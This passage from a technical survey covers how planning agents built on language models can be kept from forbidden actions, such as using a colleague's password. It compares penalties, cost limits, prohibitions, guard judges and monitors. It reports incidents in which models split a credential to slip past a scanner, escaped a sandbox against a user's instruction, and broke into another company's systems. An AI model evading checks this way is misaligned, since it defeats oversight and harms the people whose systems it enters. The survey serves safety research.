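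Even with better accounting, a positive limit can still allow a deliberate violation. Suppose that half of C's 0.20 chance of failure comes from the colleague being away. The agent could ask first and use the password only if the colleague is away. This plan succeeds with probability 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.895, with 0.1 expected violations, so it meets the limit and succeeds much more often than the mixture. Once the colleague turns out to be away, a correct update of the limit allows a full violation in that branch because the agent has planned none in the others, so the agent logs in without permission while still obeying its rule.

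Limits on expected cost suit hazards like traps and traffic, where an agent cannot avoid every risk. But the agent chooses whether to use the password. The expected number of breaches is the same for a policy that deliberately uses it in a tenth of its runs and a plan with a one-in-ten chance of an accidental breach.

Other constraints reduce this problem without removing it. *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* (2025) says earlier constrained searches mostly limited average risk or set hard thresholds. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) discusses a search by Zhang and colleagues that instead limits the conditional value at risk, an average over the worst share of outcomes. If the worst tenth of runs could average at most 0.1 violations, the agent could use B in only 1% of runs instead of 10%.

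Researchers also apply cost limits to the text that language models produce. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) treats text generation as a constrained decision process with a task cost, a safety cost and a safety budget. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) estimates λ on a small calibration set and uses it to define a single score for ranking complete responses. λ is then derived from a limit instead of picked by hand, but the limit holds on average for cases like those in the calibration set. If a violation added at most 0.15 to an agent's success score on the calibration tasks, λ might settle near 0.15, and the search would still choose a violation on a later task where it added 0.40.

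Setting the cost limit Δ to 0 turns it into a prohibition, which closes these loopholes if the cost estimates are right. At that limit, the three algorithms that Kurečka and colleagues tested stayed within the constraint about equally often.

### Prohibition and strict priority

A prohibition takes violating plans out of the comparison:

score(plan) = outcome score, if every step is admissible
score(plan) = −∞, otherwise

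*Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) uses this formula to model rule-based ethics, in a theoretical framework that it does not test on agents. In the report example, B scores −∞, so the agent chooses C whether the report is worth 10 points or 100. A prohibition therefore solves the problem of scale that affects penalties. It also saves computation, because the search doesn't need to explore anything after a forbidden step.

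The main weakness Kanwal and colleagues identify is that a prohibition may leave too few plans. A plan has to satisfy every rule at every step, so the set of admissible plans shrinks, and can eventually become empty, as the agent looks further ahead or takes more people into account. An agent that considers only the colleague will accept Plan C. If it also considers the supplier, who may have given the colleague the report in confidence, it may have to reject C as well.

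Prohibition also turns an uncertain judgement into a yes or a no. If the scorer gives the login a violation probability of 0.3 and the search forbids only steps above 0.5, B passes and wins with its full score of 0.95. If the search forbids every step with a nonzero violation probability, it may reject C because of a probability of 0.01.

Under a related rule, strict priority, the search compares plans by acceptability first and uses the outcome score only to break ties. A and C tie on acceptability, and C wins on outcome. This works well when acceptability is a yes-or-no judgement. With a graded score, exact ties are rare, so small differences in acceptability usually decide the choice. If the scorer gives A a violation probability of 0.00 and C one of 0.01, the agent must choose A, although C is far more likely to succeed. Treating scores within some margin as equal would help, but the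 developer would have to choose the margin.

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) extends strict priority to several moral theories. The people responsible for a system rank the theories and may give two of them the same rank if they have no preference or are unsure. When theories of equal rank conflict, the planner compares policies by evaluating their possible outcomes in retrospect. There is an objection to an outcome under a theory if, by that theory, another policy could have led to a better outcome and was also the better choice in expectation beforehand. The planner weights each objection by the probability of the outcome and chooses the policy with the lowest total, which Kolker and colleagues call its non-acceptability.

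In the test case, Hal is a diabetic who has lost his insulin, and his neighbour Carla has some. Hal's next delivery is 200 minutes away. In each ten-minute step without insulin, Hal dies with probability 0.6. If he takes Carla's insulin, she dies with probability 0.1 per step until he replaces it.

| Ranking of the theories | Chosen policy | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Carla's welfare first, then Hal's | Wait | 0 |
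| Hal's welfare first, then Carla's | Steal | 0 |
| Hal's and Carla's welfare equal | Steal | 0.109 |
| Both equal, with an absolute rule against stealing at the same rank | Steal | 0.237 |

In the last row, the rule against stealing is absolute in that any chance of theft breaks it. The planner still steals because the rule has the same rank as the two theories about welfare, so it raises the non-acceptability of stealing but does not prevent it. The rule would have to rank first to work as a prohibition. Kolker and colleagues show in a simpler version of the case that Hal then waits, but their larger experiment does not include that ranking.

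Any chance of a violation breaks an absolute rule, so ranking such a rule first in the report example would rule out both the one-in-ten mixture and the plan to use the password only if the colleague is away. Kolker and colleagues in any case exclude policies that choose at random, partly because randomness is arguably unacceptable in an ethical decision, but Kurečka and colleagues consider it necessary for the best result under a cost limit. The two positions reflect different problems. Random choice is a sensible way to use up a permitted amount of risk, but it makes little sense for an act that the agent has no right to commit.

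### When every plan contains a violation

Suppose the supplier has closed and the colleague has left the company, so B is the only plan the search has found. A penalty has no effect, because a search with one candidate chooses it even at a score of 0.95 − 10. If the search has found several plans and all of them are violations, the penalty lowers their scores equally and the agent takes the one with the best expected result. Hendrycks and colleagues observed a mild form of this. With perfect labels, their agents' only remaining immoral actions came from situations the underlying agent could not avoid.

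Constrained searches differ in what they do when no option satisfies the constraints. Threshold UCT takes the action with the lowest expected future cost. *ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, 2024) limits the probability that a run contains any failure, and adjusts the limit during planning because a strict one may leave no action to choose. *Constraints-of-Thought* (2025), a method for language-model planning, filters proposed actions before adding them to the tree and applies a different test if none of them passes. Kolker and colleagues contrast their planner, which picks the policy with the lowest non-acceptability, with an earlier system by Svegliato and colleagues, which may return no policy.

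For an agent with access to other people's accounts, returning no plan is often the right result. A search can allow this by always including the option to stop and tell the user that the agent could not get the report. This option has an outcome score of 0 and contains no violation, so a prohibition selects it over B. A penalty selects it only if γ exceeds 0.95, whereas 0.15 was enough while C was available. A penalty tuned on tasks with good alternatives may therefore fail on tasks without them. A cost limit of 0.1 would still let the agent use the password in one run out of ten.

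The option to stop helps only if the search does not require success. In one version of the insulin case, Kolker and colleagues made obtaining insulin a goal, assigned a cost of 1 to every step and discarded policies with an expected cost above 18.5. The planner then selected a policy of stealing the insulin, which had a non-acceptability of 0 even though the rule against stealing was in force. The cost limit had apparently removed the policy of waiting, so every remaining policy involved theft and none was better under the rule. An instruction to keep going until the task is finished could have a similar effect on an office agent. In the Unfinished-Bench tests, such an instruction raised the rate of violations.

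However, stopping can also cause harm. If Hal does nothing, he will probably die. In such cases, a planner that ranks the available violations by severity is more useful than one that returns no plan. Developers therefore have to decide for each kind of task whether inaction is an acceptable default.

### Violations belong to the whole path

After downloading the report with the colleague's password, the agent may summarise it, which is acceptable in itself. A score of only the latest step would not reflect the violation, and neither does a score of the end state, so the search has to record the violation as a cost of the path.

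The tree must carry this cost in both directions. Passing it back to earlier steps shows the search where a branch is heading. In ConstrainedZero, the chance of failure from a given step onwards is

p + (1 − p) · p′

where p is the chance of failure at that step and p′ the chance of failure later, leaving aside a discount that Moss and colleagues allow on the second term. Opening the colleague's old messages might have p = 0, but if the agent will certainly go on to use the password, p′ is 1 and so is the total. Suppose that a search instead subtracted its penalty only when choosing between actions, and passed the unpenalised 0.95 back up the tree. Opening the messages would still look like an excellent first step, and the agent would keep returning to a branch whose last step it may not take. Putting the penalty into the reward avoids this, because the backup then includes it. Hendrycks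 and colleagues found that this version prevented fewer immoral actions in their games, but they note that it lets the agent learn from consequences, which are sometimes necessary for judging an action.

The search also has to carry the cost forward to later steps. C-MCTS does this by adding the cost already on the path to the cost it predicts for the next action. If it used only the prediction, an agent that had just used the password would have its whole limit available again. The same mistake can occur between searches, because many agents start a new search after every real action. If each of ten decisions began with a new limit of 0.1, the expected number of violations could reach one per task. Threshold UCT prevents this by deducting each cost from the limit as the agent incurs it.

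The score also depends on how the search combines the steps. A sum counts every violation, so it penalizes reading ten private messages more than reading one. ConstrainedZero records only whether a run contains any failure, and the absolute rule of Kolker and colleagues works the same way. This is enough to reject B at the start, but once the agent has logged in without permission, further intrusions don't change the score. An average over steps is worse, because harmless steps dilute a violation. If acceptable steps score 1 and violations score 0, a ten-step plan with one violation averages 0.90, and ten more harmless steps raise this to 0.95.

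Discounting can also keep a violation under the cost limit. Planners often give later rewards and costs less weight, and C-MCTS does this with the costs along a path. With a discount factor of 0.95, a violation that is certain to happen after 45 steps counts as less than 0.1 of a violation, so a search with a cost limit of 0.1 would allow it. Threshold UCT permits a cost discount factor of 1, which gives a violation the same weight wherever it occurs.

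## Where the score for a step comes from, and how accurate it is

Penalties, cost limits and prohibitions all need a step scorer that marks using the colleague's password as a violation. Developers can build one from written rules, simulated completions of a plan, a model trained on labelled steps, or a language model that judges each action before the agent takes it.

| Source of the score | What it reads | What it returns | Score for the login in Plan B | What it misses |
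|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules | Log of actions, access rights, dates | Pass or fail for each rule | Fail, if a rule covers it | Anything nobody wrote a rule for |
| Rollouts | Results of simulated completions | Share that succeed | 0.95 | Whether the step is permitted |
| Process reward model | Task, earlier steps, current step | A number learned from labels | Depends on what the labels mean | Whatever the labels leave out |
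| Judge of single actions | Request, history, proposed action | A verdict, often with a reason | Unsafe, if the judge recognises it | Unfamiliar kinds of violation |

### Written rules and state checks

Rules work well for violations that show up in a log. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) checks agents that answer questions from company data such as support tickets, messages and customer records. It compares the agent's searches, the documents it opened and cited, and its answer with a contract. This machine-readable file sets out who may see which documents, when each document was created, and where the agent has to look before it claims that something does not exist. The software drafts the contract from an observed run, and a person corrects it. No language model takes part in the scoring, so the same record always gets the same score.

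One sample question in GroundEval is whether an employee called Morgan could have known by 5 March that a customer was likely to leave. The customer appears in a 12 March report on departures. An agent that answers yes because of this report may be right about the customer, but it relies on something Morgan could not have seen. GroundEval scores the answer and the path separately, and for questions like this one the path counts for 60% of the total. In one of Flynt's case studies, two language-model judges gave an agent's response 0.85 or more, but GroundEval gave it 0.000 because the agent had never opened the document its answer depended on.

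Such a rule has to be exact to reject Plan B. The colleague has permission to open the folder, and the server records the login under the colleague's name, so a rule that only checks whether the account has access to the folder would allow the plan. The contract has to state that the agent is acting for its own user and not for the colleague.

A rule also covers only what its writer foresaw. Flynt limits GroundEval to problems with evidence, such as forbidden access, documents from after the relevant date and searches that stopped too early. An agent that misled the colleague into granting access would break none of these rules.

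*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) measured how much a set of rules can miss. A script handled every case correctly in a simulated customer-support desk, and Mohammadi then planted one fault in each of several copies of its runs, fifty for each of six fault types. A checker with eight rules caught every fault of four types, including refunds paid without the required eligibility check, but none of the other two. No rule specified the sequence of tool calls, so a run that looked up the customer's order twice instead of reading the policy broke no rule. The rules also didn't cover the text of the reply.

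Mohammadi later wrote a rule for the order of the tools. It caught all fifty faults of the first missing type and raised no false alarms on the script's correct runs. But it also flagged 27 of the 47 real-agent runs that the eight rules had passed, probably because a real agent varies its steps more than a script does. Tightening the rules can therefore cause false alarms that may not show up in a test on tidy examples.

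### Rollouts measure where a step leads

A search can also score a step by trying out what follows. It runs several completions from that step and takes the share that succeed:

score(step) = successful completions / all completions

If the agent obtains the report in 19 of 20 completions after the login in Plan B, and in 16 of 20 after asking the colleague, the two steps score 0.95 and 0.80. With so few completions, the standard errors are about 0.05 and 0.09, so the two plans could sometimes be ranked in the wrong order. More completions would settle the order, but would only make the estimate of success more precise.

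A score estimated from rollouts therefore measures only how useful a step is, and does not penalize Plan B for the password. That penalty requires a scorer that evaluates whether a step is acceptable.

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), describes several refinements of rollout scoring, none of which removes this limit. Some methods score a step by how much it changes the chance of success. If the agent's best plan so far was C, with a 0.80 chance of success, and finding the password raises that chance to 0.95, the step that found it scores +0.15. Another method, OmegaPRM, uses binary search to locate the first error in a solution. It runs completions from the middle, and if some of them succeed, it looks for the error in the second half. This works for an algebra mistake, because success becomes rare after it. Success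 becomes more likely after the login, so the method would find no error there.

Rollouts can still help an acceptability scorer. Suppose a separate judge reads ten completions that begin with the agent opening the colleague's old messages, and in seven of them the agent goes on to use the password. The search can then give that first step a violation rate of 0.7, even though opening a message may look harmless. The judge still has to decide whether each login is a violation. The rate also depends on which agent runs the completions, since it would be 0 for an agent that never used the password.

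### Models trained on labelled steps

A process reward model scores a step directly, without playing it through to the end. It reads the task, the earlier steps and the current step i, and returns a score rᵢ, usually between 0 and 1. Developers typically train it as a classifier on steps with labels yᵢ of 1 or 0, by minimising

L = − Σ [ yᵢ · log rᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) · log(1 − rᵢ) ]

The loss is small when the score is close to the label. Suppose the model gives the login in Plan B a score of 0.95. If the label is 1, because the login usually leads to the report, the loss is 0.05. If the label is 0, because the login is forbidden, the loss is 3.00 and training pushes the score down. The formula is the same in both cases, so the labels alone determine what the score means.

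The best-known early labels came from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), for which Lightman and colleagues had people judge the individual steps of solutions to mathematics problems. They trained a model based on GPT-4 to classify steps, and released the labels as the PRM800K dataset. Flynt cites their work as evidence that supervising only outcomes can reward wrong reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

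Labels from people are expensive, and many later projects estimated them from rollouts instead. In the terms used for the three plans, models trained on these automatic labels learned to predict a step's usefulness rather than its correctness. Liu and colleagues make the same distinction but call usefulness "value", meaning the probability that the step will lead to the right answer. Neither kind of label covers whether a step is permitted.

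Most of this work still concerns mathematics. Liu and colleagues list eight process reward models for text, and seven of them cover mathematics, sometimes along with science or common sense. The eighth, AgentPRM, is trained on agents that shop online or play simple games. It predicts their expected return, so it would probably give the password step a high score.

Two recent models, BiRM and DuaShepherd, have one output for the correctness of a step and another for its chance of leading to a correct solution. A developer with suitable labels could add a third for acceptability. Other recent models write a critique before they give a score, and some of these follow a list of criteria, called a rubric. The rubric can require the agent to use only accounts it has permission to use. But Liu and colleagues warn that if the rubric omits an important requirement, the score can be misleading even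 when the critique reads well.

Their evidence suggests that process reward models often guide a search through multi-step reasoning better than outcome reward models do, provided the step labels are reliable. The advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, where models can learn to exploit noisy scores. Many reward models also become less accurate when the subject, difficulty or format of the reasoning differs from their training data. A step scorer that does well on a standard test may not improve a search, so developers have to test it inside one to find out.

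### Judges of single actions

Developers of agent guardrails train or prompt language models to rate the safety of an action directly, which is closer to judging acceptability. In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained a judge called TS-Guard from a general model with seven billion parameters. Before the agent carries out a tool call, TS-Guard reads the user's request, the earlier actions and their results, and the proposed call. It writes a short analysis, then decides whether the request is harmful, whether the call stems from an attack by a third party, and whether the call is safe, controversial or unsafe. During training, each output started with a reward of 1 and lost 1/3 for each wrong decision.

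The third-party attacks are prompt injections, instructions that an attacker plants in an email or web page, hoping the agent will follow them.

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGuard*, trained a smaller judge with four billion parameters. It reads the same material plus the descriptions of the available tools, and can also review a finished run. It returns a verdict of safe or unsafe and the type of risk, and in unsafe cases it also identifies the step and explains the problem. Zheng and colleagues separate the presence of a risk from the safety of the action, because an agent may come across a planted instruction and handle it correctly. In the report example, the password in the old message is a risk in any plan once the agent has read it, but only the login is a violation.

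### Why the scorer needs the history

The final download looks the same in Plans B and C, so a scorer has to read the earlier steps to tell them apart. Even those steps can look like ordinary office work when read one at a time. In Plan B, the agent searches the messages for the name of the report, copies a line of text, opens a login page and pastes the text into a form. A scorer can recognise the violation only if it identifies the text as someone else's password.

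OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a real case of this kind, from the internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods. When a scanner blocked an action because it contained a login credential, the model split the credential into pieces that the scanner did not recognise and reassembled them later. In another case, the user had told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The task's public instructions asked for results on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and the model found a way out of its restricted environment and posted them there. Posting results on GitHub is normally harmless, and only the user's earlier instruction made it a violation.

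OpenAI responded with a monitor that reads the whole run and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the remaining ones to be low severity. It did not publish rates. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long runs. A judge built on a similar model may have the same weakness, so it may fail to use the full history even when given it.

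History can also mislead a judge. Mou and colleagues found that when a prompt injection appeared anywhere in the record, many judges flagged harmless actions as well. Zheng and colleagues designed their training data to reduce this error. Their data generator writes a run up to a risky decision, then continues it in three ways: the agent takes the unsafe action, refuses, or recognises the risk and completes the task safely. Because the history is identical, the judge has to base its verdict on the action. The generator also writes a separate harmless run with the same tools, so that the judge does not learn to treat a particular tool as dangerous.

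### How the size of a step changes what a scorer can see

Designers of process reward models disagree on what counts as a step. Liu and colleagues describe a model that gives every token a value, others that merge neighbouring steps, and one that divides the text according to the model's confidence. Smaller steps show more precisely where something went wrong, but each contains less information. If each token were a step, the scorer would have to rate fragments of a password before the agent had shown what it meant to do with the password.

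Judges such as TS-Guard usually rate one tool call at a time. This suits judging acceptability, because a tool call is the point at which the agent affects something outside itself. The scorer needs the details of the call as well as the name of the tool. Mou and colleagues distinguish harmful tools from harmless tools that an agent uses with risky arguments (the values it passes to them). For example, logging in is harmless as a type of action, but logging in with a colleague's username and password is a violation.

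Larger steps create other problems. If "get the report" is a single step, the agent may write a program that searches the messages, logs in and downloads the file. A scorer that reads the program before it runs can evaluate how the parts fit together, but one that rates the step only after the agent has carried it out can't prevent a forbidden login. A single score for the whole program also doesn't show which part to change, so the agent's useful search may be discarded along with the login.

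Even with small steps, a judge may attribute a violation to the wrong step. In the customer-support test, Mohammadi told a 14-billion-parameter model to check every step, and it identified the exact faulty step for 84% of the faults it detected.

A scorer can read more than it scores. TS-Guard, for example, rates a single tool call but reads everything that came before it. The search then gets a score for each step in the tree, and the scorer can still detect a violation that the agent has spread over several steps.

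### Errors on unsafe and safe actions

Mou and colleagues built TS-Bench to test judges of single actions, using the records of agents in existing safety tests. They labelled individual tool calls as safe, controversial or unsafe, and used 7,188 of them for evaluation. In the main results, controversial calls count as unsafe.

Accuracy alone doesn't show how often a judge flags safe actions. This table shows the shares of safe calls flagged, calculated from the accuracy, detection rate and number of calls that Mou and colleagues report. The calls come from two of the existing tests: AgentDojo, which contains prompt injections, and AgentHarm, which contains harmful requests from users.

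| Judge | AgentDojo: unsafe calls caught | AgentDojo: safe calls flagged | AgentHarm: unsafe calls caught | AgentHarm: safe calls flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TS-Guard | 89% | 7% | 97% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 62% | 96% | 78% |
| ShieldAgent-THU | 97% | 54% | 96% | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92% | 25% | 46% | 23% |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 22% | 4% | 81% | 18% |

GPT-4o caught every unsafe call in AgentDojo, but it also flagged most of the safe ones. Llama-Guard-3-8B, which Meta built to moderate the text of conversations, missed most of the unsafe calls. TS-Guard had the best balance on AgentDojo. But on AgentHarm it flagged almost half of the safe calls, possibly because an action such as a web search can be harmless even when the request behind it is harmful.

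Even TS-Guard's 7% false-alarm rate matters in a search. If a plan has ten acceptable steps and the judge wrongly flags each one with an independent probability of 0.074, the chance of at least one false alarm is 54%, so a prohibition would reject more than half of such plans. The errors within a plan are probably correlated, which would lower that figure, but it can still be too high for a long branch.

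TS-Guard's largest lead was on records from a third test, ASB, where it was 95% accurate and the next best judge was 66% accurate. Part of this lead probably comes from its training data, which included records from other subject areas of ASB. AgentDojo is a fairer test because Mou and colleagues did not train TS-Guard on it.

Zheng and colleagues tested StepGuard and several other judges on the AgentDojo and AgentHarm calls. StepGuard was right on 95.7% of the AgentDojo calls, compared with 93.9% for GPT-5.4, a much larger general model. On the AgentHarm calls, StepGuard was right on 73.8% and GPT-5.4 on 68.8%. TS-Guard scored 91.7% on AgentDojo, the same as in the test by Mou and colleagues. But Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model without this kind of safety training, scored 83.0%, compared with 44.0% in their test. The model and the source of the calls were the same, so the difference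 probably comes from the prompt or the way of counting. A developer who uses a prompted model as the step scorer should measure its accuracy with the exact prompt that the search will use.

TS-Guard's accuracy on AgentHarm was 84.8% in the first test and 76.2% in the second, so even the trained judge's accuracy depends on how the test is set up.

Zheng and colleagues also tried to control the balance between the two kinds of error. During training, they measured

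Δ = accuracy on safe examples − accuracy on unsafe examples

and gave more weight to whichever group had the lower accuracy. When Δ was negative, meaning that the judge made more mistakes on safe actions, the weight on safe examples rose to 1 + λ · |Δ|, where λ sets the strength of the correction. They compared Δ with a target and ignored small differences. This reduced the gap between the two accuracies from 13 percentage points to 8. When they used the judge to guard a running agent, the agent completed up to 6.7 percentage points more of its tasks than with the ordinary training method, while the success rate of attacks rose by only 0.3 points.

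StepGuard lowered the average success rate of attacks by 77% compared with no guard on AgentDojo and a second test, AgentDyn. The agent's average success at its real tasks fell by 2.8 percentage points. These figures measure protection against attackers, and the unsafe calls in TS-Bench likewise result from either a harmful request or a prompt injection. In Plan B, the user has made a reasonable request, nobody has attacked the agent, and the agent chooses the password because it works. A judge that is 95% accurate on TS-Bench may do better or worse on violations of that kind.

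### Judges that see only the result

In the customer-support test by Mohammadi, an agent that refunds the correct amount without checking eligibility sends the customer the same reply as an agent that checks first. Mohammadi gave a model with 14 billion parameters only the customer's request and the final reply. On the four types of fault that left the reply unchanged, the model flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs. It seemed to have detected many faults that it could not have seen. But every faulty run was a copy of a correct one, so Mohammadi could compare the verdicts in pairs:

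paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their correct originals flagged

For these faults the result was exactly zero, because the model had read the same text in both cases and flagged the correct runs as often as the faulty ones. It raised 33 false alarms across all 100 correct runs.

When Mohammadi showed the same model every step and told it to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs. With every step visible, paired discrimination was 1.00 when the prompt asked about each step, but 0.69 when it asked only about the reply. A search that shows its scorer the full history can therefore still lose much of the benefit if the prompt asks whether the plan is going well.

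The judge that checked each step was much worse at catching faults in the reply itself. Some of the faulty runs ended with an invented promise to the customer, in one of four wordings. The model flagged one wording every time, but flagged the other three together in only one of 42 cases. Taking three votes from the same model brought no measurable improvement. A smaller model with eight billion parameters, given the same instruction to check each step, caught 99% of the faults but also flagged all 100 correct runs, so it was useless as a scorer.

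The judge raised no false alarms on 100 correct runs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of runs in real use contained a fault, only 55% of the judge's alarms would be correct. The faults in the test were also artificial, each a single clear error in an otherwise perfect run. Mohammadi notes that in some of these runs the reply stated a different amount from the one refunded, which gave the judge an extra clue. A violation spread over several steps would be harder to catch.

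### Agreement between judges

A developer can also check whether different judges give the same run similar scores. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ClawTrack*, scored 21 models on 320 tasks in areas such as finance, law and travel. For each turn, a language model rates the agent on goal alignment g, efficiency e, use of information i and verification of results v. Written descriptions of good and bad behaviour guide the ratings, with about 39 for each task. The score for the turn is

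process score = g · (0.4e + 0.4i + 0.2v)

Scores from four different judge models had an average pairwise correlation of 0.81, which suggests that detailed criteria can make the choice of judge less important. However, the correlation doesn't show whether the judges are right. It also wouldn't change if one judge scored every turn 0.2 lower than the others, though that judge would prune far more branches in a search with a fixed threshold.

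The four ratings mostly concern usefulness and good reasoning. The login in Plan B serves the goal, saves time and uses information that the agent has found. If the agent then checks that it has the right file, the turn could score 1. The request to the colleague in Plan C takes longer. With an efficiency rating of 0.75 and full marks on the other three, it would score 0.90. The process score alone would therefore favour logging in with the password.

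Wu and colleagues handle safety separately, in the outcome score, which drops to zero if the logs or the final state show a severe violation, such as leaking private information. This works like a prohibition, but it applies to the finished run, so a search would still need another scorer to identify the step to avoid.

Developers of the largest models also score how an agent works. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its account of the July break-in, says the company is expanding graders that assess "not only whether a task was completed, but how". These graders reward a model for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely. OpenAI gives no error rates for them.

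OpenAI reports a retrospective test of its monitors, which read an agent's written reasoning. The current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems if it had been running on that evaluation. The test favours the monitors because OpenAI had already used its knowledge of the incident to improve some of its monitoring.

The incident also shows why a grader that scores how an agent reached its result has to check whether the agent's actions were permitted. Many of the agents already had the answer to their task but believed that the evaluation also checked whether they had found it through the intended software flaw, which led many of them to continue the attack. The check they imagined would have scored whether they used the right technique, without penalizing them for breaking into another company's systems.

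## Pruning, blocking and revising branches during the search

When a step scorer flags the login in Plan B, the search can lower the branch's rank, prune it, ask the agent for a different step from the same state, or stop and consult a person. Lowering the rank makes sense when the evidence against the step is weak, because the search can still return to the branch. But if the supplier and the colleague both fail to answer, the plan that uses the login may be the highest-ranked one left. Pruning prevents this, but if the scorer was wrong, the branch is usually lost for the rest of the search. Revision replaces only the flagged step and keeps the earlier work. A person can settle questions that depend on facts the agent lacks, such as whether the colleague has agreed to share the account, but nobody wants to answer them for every step of a large search.

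*LCO* (2026) describes a filter that gives a language model several candidate actions and asks for the safest and most effective one, or −1 if all of them are significantly unsafe. The −1 lets the search stop when every option is a violation. But the model makes a single choice, so a developer can't see how it weighed safety against effectiveness.

### A search loop that records its cuts

This best-first search checks each proposed step before it extends a branch:

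```
frontier = [start]
log = []

while frontier is not empty and budget remains:
    state = remove the state with the highest outcome score
    if state finishes the task:
        return path(state), log

    repeat k times:                     # k branches from each state
        feedback = none
        repeat up to 3 times:           # one proposal, two revisions
            step = propose(state, feedback)
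            verdict, reason = check(task, path(state), step)

            if verdict is "unsure":
                verdict, reason = ask_person(task, path(state), step)

            if verdict is "allowed":
                next = simulate(state, step)
                add next to frontier with its outcome score
                break                   # go on to the next branch

            add (path(state), step, reason) to log
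            feedback = reason

return "no acceptable plan found", log
```

Suppose the agent sees the colleague's password on the screen and proposes logging in with it. The check returns "forbidden", with the reason that nobody has authorised the agent to use this account. The search logs the step and the reason, then passes the reason back to the agent, which may propose asking the colleague for access instead. That revision turns Plan B into Plan C without a new search. If all three proposals fail, the search drops the branch and continues with the others.

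The simulation can be a model's prediction or a run in a copy of the environment, so the agent takes no real actions until the search returns a plan. The check should run again when the agent carries out the plan, because the real pages may differ from the simulated ones.

The log contains only steps that a check or a person rejected. A branch still in the frontier when the budget runs out may be acceptable, so recording it as a violation would mislead anyone who later trained a model on the log.

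LATS includes an early version of this log. After a failed attempt, the language model writes a short reflection on what went wrong, and both the attempt and the reflection are added to the context for later attempts. Zhou and colleagues found that removing the reflections lowered the score on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, from 0.63 to 0.58. These reflections are about why an attempt missed the answer, but an agent could use the same mechanism to identify which means to avoid.

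### Why the check has to come before the action

Checking a proposed action takes little compute and can prevent the action, but the scorer has to infer the consequences. Simulating the action first lets the scorer judge the consequences too, if the simulation is right. After real execution, the scorer can use the actual result but can no longer prevent the action.

The early search agents scored steps after executing them. To return to an earlier state, Koh and colleagues' search resets the environment and replays the recorded actions, because the browser's back button may lose typed text or the scroll position. In the report example, the agent would log in as its colleague before anything had scored the login. It would also log in again each time the search returned to a state reached after the login.

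LATS also acts in the environment while it searches. One of its tests uses WebShop, a simulated shop in which an attempt ends with a purchase, and the search could make up to 30 attempts per task. On a real shopping site, the same search could place multiple orders for the user. LATS assumes that an agent can return to earlier states, which Zhou and colleagues list as one of the method's two main limitations.

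Koh and colleagues accept that agents in real use must not search over destructive actions, which they define as actions that change a website irreversibly. They suggest using a classifier to predict such actions, or hand-written rules for pages that are off limits. They also say that the value function "offers a natural way to encode safety constraints", including privacy and security constraints. But in their algorithm, the value function scores a state only after the agent has reached it, so a safety constraint there would penalise the login after it had happened. To prevent the login, the value function would have to score proposed actions instead.

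### Agents that treat irreversible actions differently

*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025), a later agent, builds part of this into its search. It distinguishes temporary state, such as open tabs and scroll position, from persistent state, such as cookies and data on the server. An action is destructive if it changes persistent state. Before execution, a simple rule flags most button clicks and Enter key presses as possibly destructive. The search tries safe actions early and postpones flagged ones.

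After executing an action, WebOperator checks the network traffic. It treats requests that only retrieve data as safe and those that send, change or delete data as destructive. After a destructive action, the search marks all earlier states as invalid and makes the current state the new root of the tree. When it backtracks, it first replays the steps in a separate browser tab and compares each page with a stored copy. It abandons the backtrack if they don't match.

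Only about 37% of the actions that the first rule flagged turned out to be destructive. The search postpones flagged actions instead of pruning them, so false alarms do less harm. On a set of 155 web tasks, plain tree search lowered the agent's success rate from 54.8% to 51.6%. Adding the treatment of destructive actions and a faster way to backtrack left it at 51.6%. Better rules for choosing the next action raised it to 58.7%, and the trial replays raised it to 60.0%.

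Whether an action is reversible doesn't determine whether it is acceptable. Logging in with the colleague's password counts as destructive because it changes the session data, but sending the colleague a message to ask for access also counts as destructive. Reading the colleague's private messages only retrieves data, so WebOperator would treat it as safe. An agent that uses these rules still needs a separate judgement about permission. Dihan and colleagues mention InferAct, a system that involves the user by simulating candidate actions with a second language model and warning the user before a risky one.

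### Checking a predicted result

Some actions look harmless until their consequences appear. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that changes a computer's main Python version to make a project run. The project works, but programs that depend on the old version break.

In SafePred, a language model predicts the immediate result of each proposed action and its longer-term effect on the task, then lists the safety policies that the action would violate. A fixed rule turns the list into a risk score. The agent chooses among the actions below a risk threshold. If no action is below the threshold, the model explains the risk, the agent revises its plan and the search repeats, up to a set limit. In a test on 100 computer tasks with a GPT-4o agent, SafePred raised the compliance rate from 87% to 99% and the success rate from 22% to 35%.

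Chen and colleagues also removed the feedback about risk. On the 44 tasks with long-term risks, the agent then complied every time but finished only 7 (16%). They compare this with a 35% success rate for the full system, but 35% appears to be its rate on all 100 tasks. Subtracting its successes on the other 56 tasks leaves 11 of 44, or 25%. The feedback still seems to help, but by less than the published comparison suggests. The agent without any guard finished 10 of the 44.

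In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in two setups. In one, the agent could consult a predictor and ignore its advice. In the other, a check used the prediction to block risky actions until the agent proposed one that passed. The table shows the effect of the enforced check on digital office workflows, with both scores out of 100.

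| Agent | Safety without check | Safety with check | Completion without check | Completion with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
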